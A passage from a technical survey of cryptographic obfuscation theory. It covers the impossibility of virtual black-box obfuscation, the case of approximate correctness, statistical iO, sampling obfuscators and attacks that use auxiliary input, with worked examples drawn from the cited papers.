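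The proof bounds the depth needed for each part of C#D#C′. C and C′ only compare their input with α, which takes a few layers. D does little more than evaluate pseudorandom functions (PRFs) to decrypt and re-encrypt bits, so its depth depends on theirs. Naor and Reingold, in *Number-Theoretic Constructions of Efficient Pseudo-Random Functions*, built PRFs in TC0 under either assumption.

In their Diffie–Hellman version, the key is a list of numbers a0, a1, …, an. The output on an n-bit input x is g raised to the product of a0 and every ai for which the i-th bit of x is 1. For x = 101, the output is g^(a0·a1·a3). Threshold circuits can multiply a long list of numbers in constant depth. They can also do the exponentiation in constant depth, because a stored table of powers of g turns it into another such product.

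D can stay shallow because it processes only one gate per query. The attacker does the rest of the computation and isn't limited to shallow circuits. Making the obfuscated circuit deeper doesn't prevent the attack, which works on any equivalent circuit.

The TC0 result needs a more specific assumption than the main theorem does. A large quantum computer could factor Blum integers and break the Diffie–Hellman assumption, but one-way functions might still exist. Cryptographers have since built PRFs in TC0 from lattice problems, which no known quantum algorithm solves efficiently, and the same proof works with these PRFs.

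The counterexample is about as complex as a PRF, so Barak and colleagues conclude that a class small enough to exclude it will also exclude many of the programs cryptographers need. The classes that remain are very weak, such as constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates. Barak and colleagues suggest restricting what programs do, or how they are written, instead of how much computing power they have.

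Restrictions of that kind have had some success. A point function returns 1 on a single input and 0 on all others, like a program that checks a password. *On White-box Cryptography and Obfuscation* (2008) credits Wee with obfuscating point functions without a random oracle. C by itself is almost a point function, and the impossibility arises only when the same program also contains D. Barak mentions a VBB construction for conjunctions, which check that certain input bits have certain values. In *Positive Results and Techniques*, Lynn, Prabhakaran and Sahai (2004) point to finite automata and regular expressions, which search text for patterns, as an important general class that the impossibility results leave open.

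### What happens to watermarks

Source-code recovery implies that efficient watermarking schemes are impossible if the marks must leave the program's function exactly unchanged (Theorem 8.2). This holds even without assuming that one-way functions exist.

Barak and colleagues also consider a much weaker definition of watermarking, which requires only that each attacker fail noticeably often on some program. If the size of a marked program depends only on the size of the original, such schemes cannot exist alongside efficient indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). Obfuscating a marked program removes the mark, because nobody can tell the result from an obfuscated unmarked version of the same size.

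This conflict with iO disappears if the mark is allowed to change the program's output on a few inputs. In that case, an obfuscator might help by hiding where the change is.

### One bad family or typical programs?

The 2001 result proves that a class of programs contains an unobfuscatable family, so no single obfuscator works for the whole class. It does not prove the stronger claim, often confused with this one, that obfuscation fails for typical programs in the class, meaning the ones that people would actually write or use.

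The weaker claim carries over to larger classes but not to smaller ones that leave out the unobfuscatable family. Such a family in TC0 is also a family of polynomial-size circuits, so it rules out an obfuscator for all such circuits, but it doesn't rule out one for a part of TC0 that excludes the family. An obfuscator could protect every signing program in commercial use and still fail on Sign′. It would not satisfy the definition of VBB for all circuits, but its users might never encounter the failure.

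The theorem states that the secret γ looks random to anyone who queries a randomly chosen member of the family. All members share a design that Barak and colleagues fixed in advance, and only strings and keys such as α, β and γ are chosen at random. The theorem therefore doesn't show how common such designs are among other programs, though its reference to random programs makes it easy to misread that way.

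Copy protection uses quantum states to stop people from duplicating a program. Earlier work ruled it out for certain contrived functions, under some assumptions, but *A Modular Approach to Unclonable Cryptography* (2023) gives a method that would protect a broad class of PRFs, those whose key the owner can alter so that it no longer works on two chosen inputs. The method depends on a new kind of obfuscation and, according to the paper, doesn't contradict the earlier impossibility result.

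However, a gap in an impossibility theorem is not evidence that obfuscation works. Designers have tried to write "white-box" versions of the ciphers DES and AES, whose keys should stay hidden even from someone who reads the code. According to *On White-box Cryptography and Obfuscation*, attackers had broken the proposed versions by 2008, and it was still unknown whether secure ones exist. The 2001 theorem could not settle this, because AES is not one of the PRFs that Barak and colleagues designed. Later theorems do cover natural functions if the attacker has additional information. *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2014) extends the impossibility to every PRF family in that setting, provided that iO exists.

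Barak and colleagues called the virtual black-box approach to general-purpose obfuscation "inherently flawed", but thought that programs might still be unintelligible in some other precise sense. They left open iO, obfuscators for restricted but useful classes of functions, and obfuscators that preserve a program's output on most inputs instead of all of them. They also left open obfuscators for programs that take no real input and only draw random samples from some distribution. For those programs, they could rule out only the stricter of two definitions, in which the simulator has to match the attacker's entire output instead of a single bit.

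## Does it help if the obfuscated program may make mistakes?

The proofs so far assume that the obfuscated program agrees with the original on every input. Few users need this. Someone running a translation model, for example, would hardly notice one wrong answer in a billion. Even rare errors could also make the attack fail, because it depends on running the obfuscated code on α, a single input among 2^k. Whether allowing errors makes VBB obfuscation possible depends very little on how many are allowed.

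### Errors that depend on the obfuscator's coins

Barak and colleagues first consider an obfuscator that may err on any input, but seldom on any particular one. In their Definition 4.1, a randomly chosen circuit F is an ε-approximate implementation of a function f if, for every input x,

Pr[F(x) = f(x)] ≥ 1 − ε.

The probability is over the obfuscator's random choices, and x is fixed. Averaging over x instead would allow useless programs. For example, a program that checks signatures outputs 0 on every input that anyone without the signing key can find. A program that always outputs 0 agrees with this checker on nearly all inputs, yet rejects every genuine signature. Definition 4.1 excludes the always-0 program because it is wrong on a genuine signature with probability 1.

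Even this strict definition leaves room for an obfuscator that defeats the original attack. The attacker works through the copy of C one gate at a time, sending encrypted bits to D's operation Hom. Hom computes the randomness for each reply from the query itself, so the ciphertexts that the attacker sends late in the process depend on all the gates that came before. A malicious obfuscator can exploit this as follows:

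1. Pick at random one of exponentially many circuits that compute C.
2. Simulate the attack on this circuit, and find a query to Hom that the attacker would not make for the other circuits.
3. Publish the circuit with a copy of D that answers this one query wrongly.

For example, the obfuscator could put 100 extra gates in a row on one wire of C, each computing either x AND x or x OR x. These gates don't change the wire's value, but the attacker has to send Hom a different truth table for each kind. There are 2^100 such circuits, and a typical query after the last extra gate comes up for only about one of them. Any fixed input therefore has a tiny chance of being the corrupted one, which satisfies the definition, but the attack still fails every time.

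### Making the attacker's queries unpredictable

The obfuscator succeeds because it can predict the attacker's queries. If the attacker could replace each ciphertext with a fresh random encryption of the same bit before sending it, the query would depend on the layout of C only through the two encrypted bits and the truth table. Each bit has two possible values and there are 2^4 = 16 truth tables, so there are 2 × 2 × 16 = 64 cases.

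In each case, a random query gets a wrong answer with probability at most ε. The obfuscator might choose a circuit that leads the attacker to the worst case, but this multiplies the probability by at most 64, so each query to Hom fails with probability at most 64ε. With a million gates and ε = 10^−10, the chance that at least one of these queries fails is at most 0.64%.

Letting the user choose the random string r that Hom uses in its reply, which is the obvious way to get fresh encryptions, would make the encryption worthless. An encryption of b has the form (r, f_K(r) ⊕ b), so anyone could decrypt it by asking Hom for an encryption of 0 with the same r. The reply would contain f_K(r), which reveals b.

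Barak and colleagues solve this with what they call an invoker-randomizable pseudorandom function. It takes two inputs, x and r, and has two properties:

- Its outputs look random to anyone without the key, even someone who chooses both x and r.
- For every fixed x, a uniformly random r gives a uniformly random output.

They build one from an ordinary PRF g and a family of pseudorandom permutations p, which are PRFs that never map two inputs to the same output. The function computes a key S = g(x) and outputs p_S(r). Since p_S only rearranges the possible values of r, a random r gives a random output. A block cipher such as AES could serve as p.

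In the new version of D, the user sends r along with each query to Hom, and Hom uses the output of this function as its encryption randomness. An attacker who picks r at random gets a truly random encryption. One who picks r deliberately still cannot predict or control the randomness Hom uses, so queries still reveal nothing.

By Theorem 4.3, if one-way functions exist, there is a family of circuits whose source code an attacker can recover from any ε-approximate implementation with probability at least 1 − ε·p(k), for some polynomial p. This attack is randomized, whereas the original was deterministic. The unobfuscatable signature schemes, encryption schemes and PRFs also have versions that remain unobfuscatable when this kind of error is allowed.

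### Errors that are always in the same place

Definition 4.1 does not allow an obfuscator to get the same inputs wrong every time, but many approximations do this. For instance, a compressed copy of a neural network may agree with the original on most inputs and always fail on the rest.

An approximation in the sense of Definition 4.1 is usually accurate on average as well. If ε = 1%, at least 90% of the obfuscated copies agree with the original on at least 90% of inputs, whatever distribution the inputs come from. The converse is false, and the 2001 counterexample doesn't work if the obfuscated program only has to be accurate on average. A program that always returns zeros agrees with C on all inputs but α, and the attack needs the value at α. Barak and colleagues left open whether an obfuscator could exist if its programs only had to be right on most inputs from a given distribution, such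 as the uniform one.

Bitansky and Paneth (2013), in *On the impossibility of approximate obfuscation and applications to resettable cryptography*, proved that obfuscation remains impossible in general even if the obfuscated program may make mistakes. They constructed robust unobfuscatable functions, each of which contains a secret. An attacker can recover the secret from any program that agrees with the function on even slightly more than half of all inputs. The journal version, *On Non-Black-Box Simulation and the Impossibility of Approximate Obfuscation* (2015), describes the question, raised in 2001, as settled.

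The proof assumes that trapdoor permutations exist, which is a stronger assumption than the existence of one-way functions. Trapdoor permutations are easy to compute but hard to invert without a secret, and RSA is the standard candidate.

No result of this kind could extend to programs that are correct on less than half of the inputs. Suppose two functions with different keys differ on every input. A program that follows the first function on half of the inputs and the second on the other half agrees with each equally often, so nothing determines which key it contains.

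*On Obfuscation with Random Oracles* (Canetti, Kalai and Paneth, 2015) uses these functions to rule out VBB obfuscators that rely on a random oracle. It shows that if an obfuscator's programs are right with probability at least 1/2 + ε, averaged over both the inputs and the obfuscator's coins, then with probability at least ε/2 it outputs a program that agrees with the original on at least 1/2 + ε/2 of the inputs. Such a program reveals the entire key. An obfuscator that is right 60% of the time would therefore produce a fully breakable program at least one time in twenty, while VBB allows only a negligible failure rate.

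Bitansky and Paneth also consider obfuscated programs that may refuse to answer but never give a wrong answer. In this case, assuming that one-way functions exist is enough to prove that obfuscation is impossible in general, even if the program refuses with probability close to 1. Refusals are easier to deal with than errors because the attacker can see them.

### Spreading the secret over all inputs

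The 2001 counterexample is fragile because it depends on one input, α. A robust version has to let the attacker learn the same thing from queries at random inputs, a property known as random self-reducibility. In *Public-Key Watermarking Schemes for Pseudorandom Functions*, Yang, Yu and colleagues describe Bitansky and Paneth's construction in these terms and give a related one that is simple enough to follow in full.

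Their function contains random strings α and β, a secret s, a PRF F with its key, and the keys of a fully homomorphic encryption scheme. An input consists of a mode number, a string x and a ciphertext c:

- Mode 0 returns an encryption of α.
- Mode 1 returns F(x, c).
- Mode 2 returns F(x ⊕ α, c) ⊕ β.
- Mode 3 decrypts c to a string m and returns F(x ⊕ m ⊕ β, c) ⊕ s.

An attacker with the code of a program that computes this function recovers s in three steps:

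1. Use mode 0 to get an encryption of α.
2. Pick x and c at random and get F(x, c) from mode 1. Then run the program's code homomorphically in mode 2 on the encrypted string x ⊕ α. The two copies of α cancel, so the result is an encryption of F(x, c) ⊕ β. Removing F(x, c) leaves an encryption of β.
3. Pick new random strings x and γ, and turn the encryption of β into a fresh encryption c of β ⊕ γ. Mode 3 returns F(x ⊕ γ, c) ⊕ s, and mode 1 on x ⊕ γ returns F(x ⊕ γ, c). The exclusive-or of the two answers is s.

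With α = 1011 and β = 0110 as before, suppose the attacker picks x = 0101 in step 2 and F returns 0011 (leaving out c). The encrypted string is 0101 ⊕ 1011 = 1110. On this input, mode 2 computes F(0101) ⊕ 0110 = 0101. XORing the result with 0011 gives 0110, which is β. Any other x would also have worked, whereas in the original construction the attacker needed C's answer at α.

Someone with only oracle access cannot carry out step 2, because they have no code to run on an encrypted input. To make the values of F cancel, they would need two queries whose strings differ by exactly α, but all the answers they have seen look random.

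Each query in the attack looks random on its own, so the program's errors cannot target it. The attacker repeats each step many times and takes the most common result. Steps 2 and 3 each use two of the four modes. If the program is wrong on fewer than 1/8 of all inputs, both answers are right more than half the time, even if all the errors fall in those two modes. Yang and colleagues raise this limit to about 1/6 with a small change to the function.

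They also have a version that needs only one-way functions, in which an extra mode replaces homomorphic encryption, as Hom did in 2001. That version tolerates errors on only a negligible fraction of inputs. To tolerate more, the attacker would have to take a majority vote at every gate, and the number of repetitions would grow exponentially with the size of the circuit.

Bitansky and Paneth's functions tolerate far more errors, but each output includes a verification key that the attack needs, so the outputs do not look random. Yang and colleagues constructed the first robust unobfuscatable functions that are also pseudorandom.

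Robust families are also useful for building zero-knowledge protocols, in which a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the protocol from *From the Impossibility of Obfuscation to a New Non-Black-Box Simulation Technique*, by Bitansky and Paneth, the verifier chooses an unobfuscatable function and lets the prover query it. The prover then shows that either the statement is true or they know the function's key. A cheating prover can only query the function, even if they can reset the verifier and start again, so they cannot learn the key. The security proof uses a simulator that has the verifier's code and can extract the key from it. A dishonest verifier may break off the protocol, so the simulator must be able to extract the key from a program that sometimes gives no answer. Bitansky and Paneth later used functions that remain unobfuscatable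 in this case to reduce the assumption behind such protocols to the existence of one-way functions.

### Attackers with unlimited computing power

Cryptographers have asked the same question about indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). Statistical iO must hold even against attackers with unlimited computing power. Goldwasser and Rothblum showed in 2007 that statistical iO with perfect correctness is impossible, under a widely believed assumption in complexity theory. An approximate version, which allows some mistakes, would still have been valuable because it would be enough to build public-key encryption from one-way functions.

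*The Final Nail in the Coffin of Statistically-Secure Obfuscator* (Volkovich, 2021) gives a short argument for the perfect case. Let C be any circuit with a one-bit output, and let Z be a circuit of the same size that always outputs 0. If C outputs 1 on some input, no obfuscation of C can equal an obfuscation of Z, because C and Z compute different functions. If C never outputs 1, the obfuscations of C and Z have almost the same distribution, so some random strings r and r′ give O(C; r) = O(Z; r′). The pair (r, r′) is a short, easily checked proof that C never outputs 1. If every such circuit had a short proof, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, which most complexity theorists consider very unlikely.

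This argument fails if the obfuscator can make errors, because a faulty obfuscation of C might equal an obfuscation of Z. Volkovich extends the argument to obfuscators that, with probability at least 1 − ε, output a program that is correct on every input. If C outputs 1 on some input, the statistical distance between the distributions of obfuscations of C and Z is still at least 1 − 2ε, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. A short interactive proof can then replace the pair (r, r′), which implies NP ⊆ coAM. This is also considered very unlikely.

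If the obfuscated circuit only has to be right on most inputs, comparing C with the all-zero program Z doesn't help, because the obfuscator may return Z when C outputs 1 on just a few inputs. *On Statistically Secure Obfuscation with Approximate Correctness* (Brakerski, Brzuska and Fleischhacker, 2016) instead uses a PRF as the baseline. It shows that statistical iO is impossible even with a minimal correctness requirement, if one-way functions exist and NP is not contained in AM ∩ coAM. If one-way functions do not exist, an average-case version of approximate statistical iO exists. Volkovich's result doesn't need one-way functions but covers only the stricter kind of correctness, so neither result implies the other.

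Brakerski and colleagues also study obfuscators for which the obfuscations of equivalent circuits only need to be mildly correlated. A trivial construction achieves this for some parameters, and their impossibility proof rules it out for others. No one knows whether it is possible in the small range between them, but an obfuscator in that range would still yield public-key encryption from one-way functions. None of this affects ordinary iO, which only has to resist efficient attackers.

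### Programs that draw samples

A sampling program takes random bits and produces an output from some distribution, like a program that deals a hand of cards, so there is no single right answer to preserve. Barak and colleagues define a sampling obfuscator (Definition 6.1) as one that produces a program that samples exactly the same distribution as the original and is at most polynomially larger. The simulator can request independent samples but cannot choose the random bits behind them, and its probability of outputting 1 must match the attacker's.

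A strong sampling obfuscator (Definition 6.2) must meet a stricter requirement. The attacker can output a string of any length, and no efficient test, even one given the original program, can distinguish that string from the simulator's output.

If one-way functions exist, the strong version is impossible. The proof uses a message authentication code, whose tags nobody can forge without the key K. Let C_K be a program that outputs a random message with its tag, and let the attacker output the obfuscated program it received. The simulator sees q tagged messages and must output a program that looks equally good. The test reads K from the original program, draws q + 1 samples from the program being tested, and checks that all the messages are different and all the tags are valid.

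The attacker's program passes unless a message repeats, which is rare. If the simulator's program passed, at least one of its q + 1 tagged messages would be new, so the simulator would have forged a tag. This attack closely resembles the simple attack on the strictest versions of VBB, in which the attacker also just returns the program, and it is equally weak evidence.

When Barak and colleagues wrote in 2010, it was still an open question whether the weaker version is possible. The main attack does not carry over, because the attacker has to run the program on inputs of their choice. Someone with a sampler's code can choose its random bits, but the obfuscator is allowed to change which bits produce which sample.

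They did show that building an efficient sampling obfuscator would settle a question in complexity theory, by proving that no efficient algorithm solves every problem in SZK, the class of problems with statistical zero-knowledge proofs. Such an obfuscator would provide one-way functions, which can be used to build a pseudorandom generator G that stretches n/2 random bits into n random-looking ones. G's samples look like those of a program U that outputs n truly random bits, so by Definition 6.1 the obfuscations of G and U must look alike to every efficient algorithm. But U can output all 2^n strings, and G at most 2^(n/2) of them. Telling such programs apart is a problem in SZK, and no efficient algorithm could do it for the obfuscated versions.

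A language model is a program of this kind when its temperature is above zero, because chance then affects the choice of each token. If its owner fixes the prompt and users can only ask for another sample, Definition 6.1 applies and the 2001 theorem doesn't. If users can supply prompts, the model is a randomised program with an input. Barak and colleagues extend the definition to such programs by giving the simulator an oracle that draws a fresh answer to each query. Deterministic programs are a special case in which the answer never varies, so an obfuscator for all randomised programs with inputs would also work for all circuits, which Theorem 3.8 shows is impossible.

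## Are natural programs safe when the attacker knows something else?

The counterexamples above, including the ones that tolerate errors, are programs that cryptographers designed to give away their own secrets. An ordinary PRF or signing program might still be safe to obfuscate if the attacker has nothing except the obfuscated program, as VBB assumes. Real attackers usually know more, and cryptographers call this extra knowledge auxiliary input. If the definition has to allow for auxiliary input, the impossibility extends to every family of PRFs and to many standard encryption and signature schemes, provided that iO exists.

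### Two ways to delegate

Goldwasser and Kalai's 2005 paper *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input* illustrates the problem with an assistant called Bob. Alice wants Bob to handle her travel email, so she gives him an obfuscated program that contains her secret key. The program decrypts a message and outputs it only if it starts with "subject:travel". A month later she gives him a second program that does the same for "subject:recruiting". Both programs contain the same key, but VBB only limits what Bob can learn from either one alone and guarantees nothing about the two together.

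Goldwasser and Kalai therefore give the attacker and the simulator the same extra string z. An obfuscator O is VBB with dependent auxiliary input if for every PPT attacker A there are a PPT simulator S and a negligible function μ such that, for every circuit C in the family, every z of polynomial length and every yes-or-no property π,

| Pr[A(O(C), z) = π(C, z)] − Pr[S^C(1^|C|, z) = π(C, z)] | ≤ μ(|C|).

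The string z may depend on C in any way. For the travel program, z would be the obfuscated recruiting program.

In the other example, Alice and Carol have separate signing keys and share Bob as an assistant. Alice gives him a program that signs only documents about personal matters, and Carol gives him one that signs only documents about student affairs. Alice's program is auxiliary input for someone attacking Carol's, but it doesn't depend on Carol's key. To model this, the definition with independent auxiliary input fixes z first, then picks C at random from the family, and requires the gap to be small only on average over C. This is easier to achieve, so an impossibility result for independent auxiliary input is stronger.

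The two definitions differ for point functions, such as password checkers. Goldwasser and Kalai prove that any VBB obfuscator for point functions also withstands independent auxiliary input. Dependent auxiliary input can break such an obfuscator. For a point function that accepts only the n-bit input x, Wee's obfuscator publishes 3n random n-bit strings τ1, τ2, …, along with the bits ⟨x, τ1⟩, ⟨π(x), τ2⟩, ⟨π(π(x)), τ3⟩ and so on. Here π is a permutation that is very hard to invert, and ⟨u, v⟩ is 1 if u and v both have a 1 in an odd number of positions.

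Suppose the attacker also has the list x ⊕ R, π(x) ⊕ R, π(π(x)) ⊕ R, …, in which the same random string R masks every entry. This list alone should not reveal x. But

⟨x ⊕ R, τ1⟩ ⊕ ⟨x, τ1⟩ = ⟨R, τ1⟩,

and the attacker can compute the left-hand side from the list and the obfuscated program. Each entry gives one linear equation in the bits of R. For n = 128, the attacker gets 384 equations in 128 unknowns, solves them for R, and removes R from the first entry to get x. An earlier obfuscator by Canetti does tolerate dependent auxiliary input, though under a strong version of the Diffie–Hellman assumption and with a weaker guarantee, in which the gap between attacker and simulator may be any chosen inverse polynomial instead of negligible.

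### Pseudo-entropy

If a PRF has a 128-bit key and one-bit outputs, its outputs on 1,000 inputs contain at most 128 bits of real randomness, because the key determines all of them. But they look like 1,000 independent coin tosses to an efficient observer without the key. This apparent randomness is called pseudo-entropy.

The formal definition uses min-entropy. A random value has min-entropy at least p if no outcome has probability above 2^−p. A family of circuits has pseudo-entropy at least p if there is a set I of polynomially many inputs on which the outputs of a random circuit C from the family can be replaced with values Y that have min-entropy at least p, and no efficient algorithm that queries the circuit can tell whether they were replaced.

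A family has super-polynomial pseudo-entropy if such a set exists for every polynomial p. All PRF families have this property, because the set can include as many inputs as necessary. Secure private-key and public-key encryption schemes also have it if the program gets its random coins by applying a secret PRF to the message. The same holds for signature schemes that use a PRF in this way instead of fresh randomness. If no signature on a given message has probability above 1/2, each message's signature contributes at least one bit, and signatures on t messages contribute at least t bits.

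A function that is hard to predict may still have zero pseudo-entropy. If its outputs are hard to compute but easy to check, anyone can tell when random values replace them. For the same reason, it isn't obvious whether a trained neural network has any pseudo-entropy.

### Why random outputs have no short program

An obfuscated PRF is a fairly short program that gives the right outputs on I. Someone with oracle access can look up all those outputs, but a counting argument shows that they cannot find a short program that produces them.

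Suppose programs are 10 bits long, with shorter ones padded to that length, and I contains 14 inputs with one-bit outputs. There are 2^10 = 1,024 programs and 2^14 = 16,384 possible lists of outputs. Each program produces one list, so at least 15,360 lists have no program. A random list has a program with probability at most 1,024/16,384 = 1/16. Every extra input halves this bound, so with 30 inputs it is 2^−20, or about one in a million.

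In general, if programs have m bits and the list has min-entropy m + k, the probability is at most 2^m × 2^−(m+k) = 2^−k. For an obfuscated program of a million bits and k = 128, a set of 1,000,128 inputs is enough. The obfuscator's designer can choose any polynomial size m, and a larger m requires a larger set I, so the theorems require super-polynomial pseudo-entropy.

The real outputs of C on I have a short program, namely O(C). Suppose an efficient algorithm could find such a program by querying C. If random values replaced the outputs on I, the algorithm would almost always fail, because a short program would almost never exist. Its success or failure would therefore distinguish the real outputs from random ones, which contradicts the definition of pseudo-entropy.

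So the attacker has a short program for C's outputs and the simulator cannot get one. This alone does not violate VBB, because the attacker in that definition outputs only a single bit. The auxiliary input must therefore let the attacker use the short program to answer a yes-or-no question.

### The 2005 theorems

Goldwasser and Kalai do this with programs that require a proof as input. A problem is in the class NP if every instance with the answer yes has a short proof, called a witness, that an efficient algorithm can check. For example, a logical formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to its variables makes it true, and that assignment is the witness. Deciding whether a formula is satisfiable is NP-complete, which means every problem in NP can be translated into it.

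A point-filter function contains a public statement x and a secret bit b, and outputs b only when given a witness for x. Let x be the statement "some program of at most m bits produces C's outputs on I". The obfuscated program O(C) is a witness, so anyone who has it can get b. If the point-filter function is obfuscated well enough to hide b from everyone else, it can serve as the auxiliary input.

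This leads to the theorem that, with dependent auxiliary input, either point-filter functions cannot be obfuscated for any NP-complete problem, or no family with super-polynomial pseudo-entropy can be obfuscated. Goldwasser and Kalai could not determine which is true. They did show that if a problem has a suitable hard-core predicate, a bit that is easy to compute from any witness and hard to compute without one, then its point-filter functions can be obfuscated in the weaker sense with an inverse-polynomial gap.

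Their other main theorem covers independent auxiliary input and needs no unproved assumption. It concerns filter functions, which compute C(x) only for users who supply a witness for x. For example, a certificate authority might sign a pair (N, y) only for someone who knows a square root of y modulo N. For N = 77 and y = 15, the user could enter 13, because 13² = 169 = 2 × 77 + 15. The theorem applies if the witnesses are for an NP-complete problem and C comes from a PRF family or one of the encryption or signature schemes described above.

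The proof assumes that an obfuscator for filter functions exists and uses that obfuscator to build the auxiliary input. This input is an obfuscated filter function built from another random circuit K, chosen independently of C. This second function returns K(x*) to anyone with a witness for x*, the statement that a short program reproduces the first filter function's answers on a fixed set. The obfuscated first function is such a witness, but someone who can only query the first function has no witness and cannot predict K(x*).

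The theorem is unconditional, although the PRFs it applies to exist only if one-way functions do. Its weakness is that few practical programs require users to supply a solution to an NP-complete problem before responding.

### Locking a bit with witness encryption

Bitansky and colleagues resolved the either-or theorem in 2014 by replacing the obfuscated point-filter function with witness encryption, which uses a statement in place of a key. Anyone with a witness for the statement can decrypt the message. If the statement is false, no efficient algorithm can learn anything about the message.

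iO is enough to build it. To encrypt a bit b under a statement x, obfuscate the point-filter function for x and b. If x is false, no input makes the function output b, so the versions with b = 0 and b = 1 compute the same function, and iO guarantees that nobody can tell them apart.

The attack on an obfuscated circuit C works as follows:

1. Let m be the maximum size of O(C), and choose a set I on which the family has pseudo-entropy at least m + k.
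2. Let x be the statement that some circuit of size at most m produces the outputs C(I).
3. Pick a random bit b and encrypt it under x. The ciphertext is the auxiliary input.
4. The attacker uses O(C) as the witness and decrypts b.

Witness encryption guarantees secrecy only for false statements, but here x is true, even though the simulator has no witness for it. Bitansky and colleagues therefore use pseudo-entropy to prove that a simulator cannot find b. Suppose a simulator guessed b with probability noticeably above 1/2. Someone could test this by querying an oracle on I, encrypting a random bit under the resulting statement, running the simulator, and checking its guess. By the definition of pseudo-entropy, the success rate must stay almost the same if random values Y replace C's outputs on I. But the counting argument shows that x is then false except with probability at most 2^−k, so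 the ciphertext hides b and the simulator can only guess.

Instead of a random bit, the ciphertext can contain any fact about C that queries do not reveal, such as the first bit of a PRF's key. The attacker then recovers that fact with certainty, but the simulator still cannot. Therefore, if witness encryption for an NP-complete problem exists, no family with super-polynomial pseudo-entropy can satisfy VBB with dependent auxiliary input.

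### Auxiliary input that anyone could prepare in advance

The ciphertext in this attack depends on C through the outputs C(I). Bitansky and colleagues use iO and a puncturable PRF to extend the result to auxiliary input that is independent of C.

A puncturable PRF lets the key's owner make a second key that works on every input except one. Even someone with this punctured key cannot tell the missing output from a random one. The standard construction uses a binary tree, in which a pseudorandom generator expands the value at each node into the values of its two children. Each input is a path from the root to a leaf, and the output is the value at that leaf. To puncture the key at 101, the owner gives out the values at nodes 0, 11 and 100. These are enough to compute the outputs for the other seven three-bit inputs, but not for 101.

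Let G be such a PRF with a one-bit output and a random key s, and let T be a program that takes the code of another program P as input:

T(P) = G_s(P(I)), for any P of at most m bits.

T runs P on every input in I and applies G_s to the list of results. The auxiliary input is an iO obfuscation of T. An attacker runs this obfuscated T on O(C) and gets the bit G_s(C(I)). Like D in the 2001 proof, T works on any code that computes the right function, however scrambled.

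The simulator can query C to get the whole list C(I), but T accepts only short programs, and the list is too long to write into one. In the small example, the simulator would have 14 bits of output and room for only 10 bits of program. The proof that it cannot find the bit in some other way has three steps:

1. Replace C's outputs on I with random values Y. The simulator's success rate barely changes, or it would violate the definition of pseudo-entropy.
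2. Replace the key inside T with a key punctured at Y. No program of m bits produces Y, except with probability at most 2^−k, so T never needs the missing output and still computes the same function. By the guarantee of iO, the simulator cannot notice the change.
3. The simulator now has to predict G_s(Y) from a program that contains only the punctured key. The bit looks like a coin toss, so the simulator is right about half the time.

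T does not depend on which circuit the owner later picks from the family, so anyone who knows the family, the set I and the size limit could prepare the obfuscated T in advance. The same copy would work against almost every circuit in the family.

The result seems odd because it uses the existence of one kind of obfuscation to rule out another. The attack on the obfuscation of C needs a good obfuscator for T to hide the secret s from the simulator. Otherwise, the simulator could read s from the code of T and compute G_s(C(I)) from queries, and the attacker would have no advantage.

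### Simulators that nobody can find

The attack does not show that plain VBB is impossible for every PRF, even though an attacker could have the obfuscated T built in. Goldwasser and Kalai had warned against that inference in 2005. Plain VBB allows a different simulator for each attacker, so the simulator for this attacker could have the key s built in, query C on I, and compute G_s(C(I)) directly. With auxiliary input, the simulator has to be fixed before z, so it cannot contain the key hidden in z.

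But a simulator with s built in gives little assurance to someone who relies on the obfuscated program. It exists mathematically, yet finding it from the attacker's code would require extracting s from an obfuscated program. In a security proof, a successful attack usually yields an algorithm for some hard problem. If nobody can find the simulator, nobody can write down that algorithm either, and an attacker could break the obfuscation in practice without breaking the assumption behind it.

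A stricter definition avoids this by requiring a universal simulator, a single efficient algorithm that takes the attacker's code as input and matches that attacker's behaviour. A universal simulator can match both an attacker that always prints 1 and one that always prints 0, because it can use their code to distinguish them, so the earlier argument against a single simulator doesn't apply.

Bitansky and colleagues prove that requiring a universal simulator is equivalent to requiring security with auxiliary input. A universal simulator can handle an attacker with auxiliary input z, because that attacker is equivalent to one with z written into its code. For the converse, suppose an attacker runs its auxiliary input as a program on O(C). The simulator for this attacker receives the same program as its own auxiliary input and has to match it, whatever the program is, so the simulator is universal.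 The equivalence is with dependent auxiliary input if the obfuscator has to work for every circuit, and with independent auxiliary input if it has to work only for a random circuit.

If iO exists, PRFs therefore cannot have VBB obfuscation with a universal simulator. These theorems don't rule out plain VBB obfuscation of an ordinary PRF, but some of its simulators would be impossible to find efficiently.

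### Is the auxiliary input contrived too?

The 2001 result used contrived programs, and one could object that the later theorems just use contrived auxiliary input instead. Alice might well give Bob two decryption programs, but she has no reason to give him a witness encryption of her own key or an obfuscated program that checks whether other programs are short.

The main reply is that designers need a guarantee that holds when the obfuscated program is combined with other components. Bitansky and colleagues give the example of a zero-knowledge protocol in which the prover sends the verifier an obfuscated program. To prove that the verifier learns nothing else, we would like to treat the verifier as an attacker on the obfuscation and use its simulator. But the verifier also sees the statement and the prover's other messages, so the simulator has to work with those too. The same problem arose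 for zero-knowledge proofs in the 1980s. Without auxiliary input in the definition, protocols could not safely be run even one after another, and the definition that included it became standard.

This is a good argument for the stronger definition, but it doesn't show that obfuscated PRFs are unsafe. A definition that covers all auxiliary input is sufficient for composition, but a particular protocol may need only a much weaker one. The theorems don't show that Bob can combine his two programs to read the rest of Alice's mail.

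An attacker also gains less from these attacks than from the 2001 attack, which recovers a program's entire source code. With independent auxiliary input, the attacker learns one bit, G_s(C(I)), that has no meaning outside the attack. With dependent auxiliary input, the attacker can learn a bit of the key, but only because someone who knew that bit encrypted it. In both cases the attacker uses the obfuscated program to prove possession of the code and doesn't have to extract anything from it.

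Aaronson, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *New Approaches for Quantum Copy-Protection*, observe that programs with an irremovable watermark are a natural class that is immune to counterexamples of the 2001 kind, because recovering the source would remove the mark. Some PRFs can carry such marks if a few of their outputs are changed. The marked programs are still PRFs, so the theorem about auxiliary input covers them, even though their code does not reveal the original program.

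The theorems therefore rule out a general guarantee for natural functions, but not narrower ones. A designer who wants to use an obfuscated PRF in a larger system has to prove that it is safe alongside the other information in that system. The 2001 and 2005 results still hold if there is a shared public random string, which makes non-interactive zero-knowledge proofs possible.

### Do the assumptions still hold?

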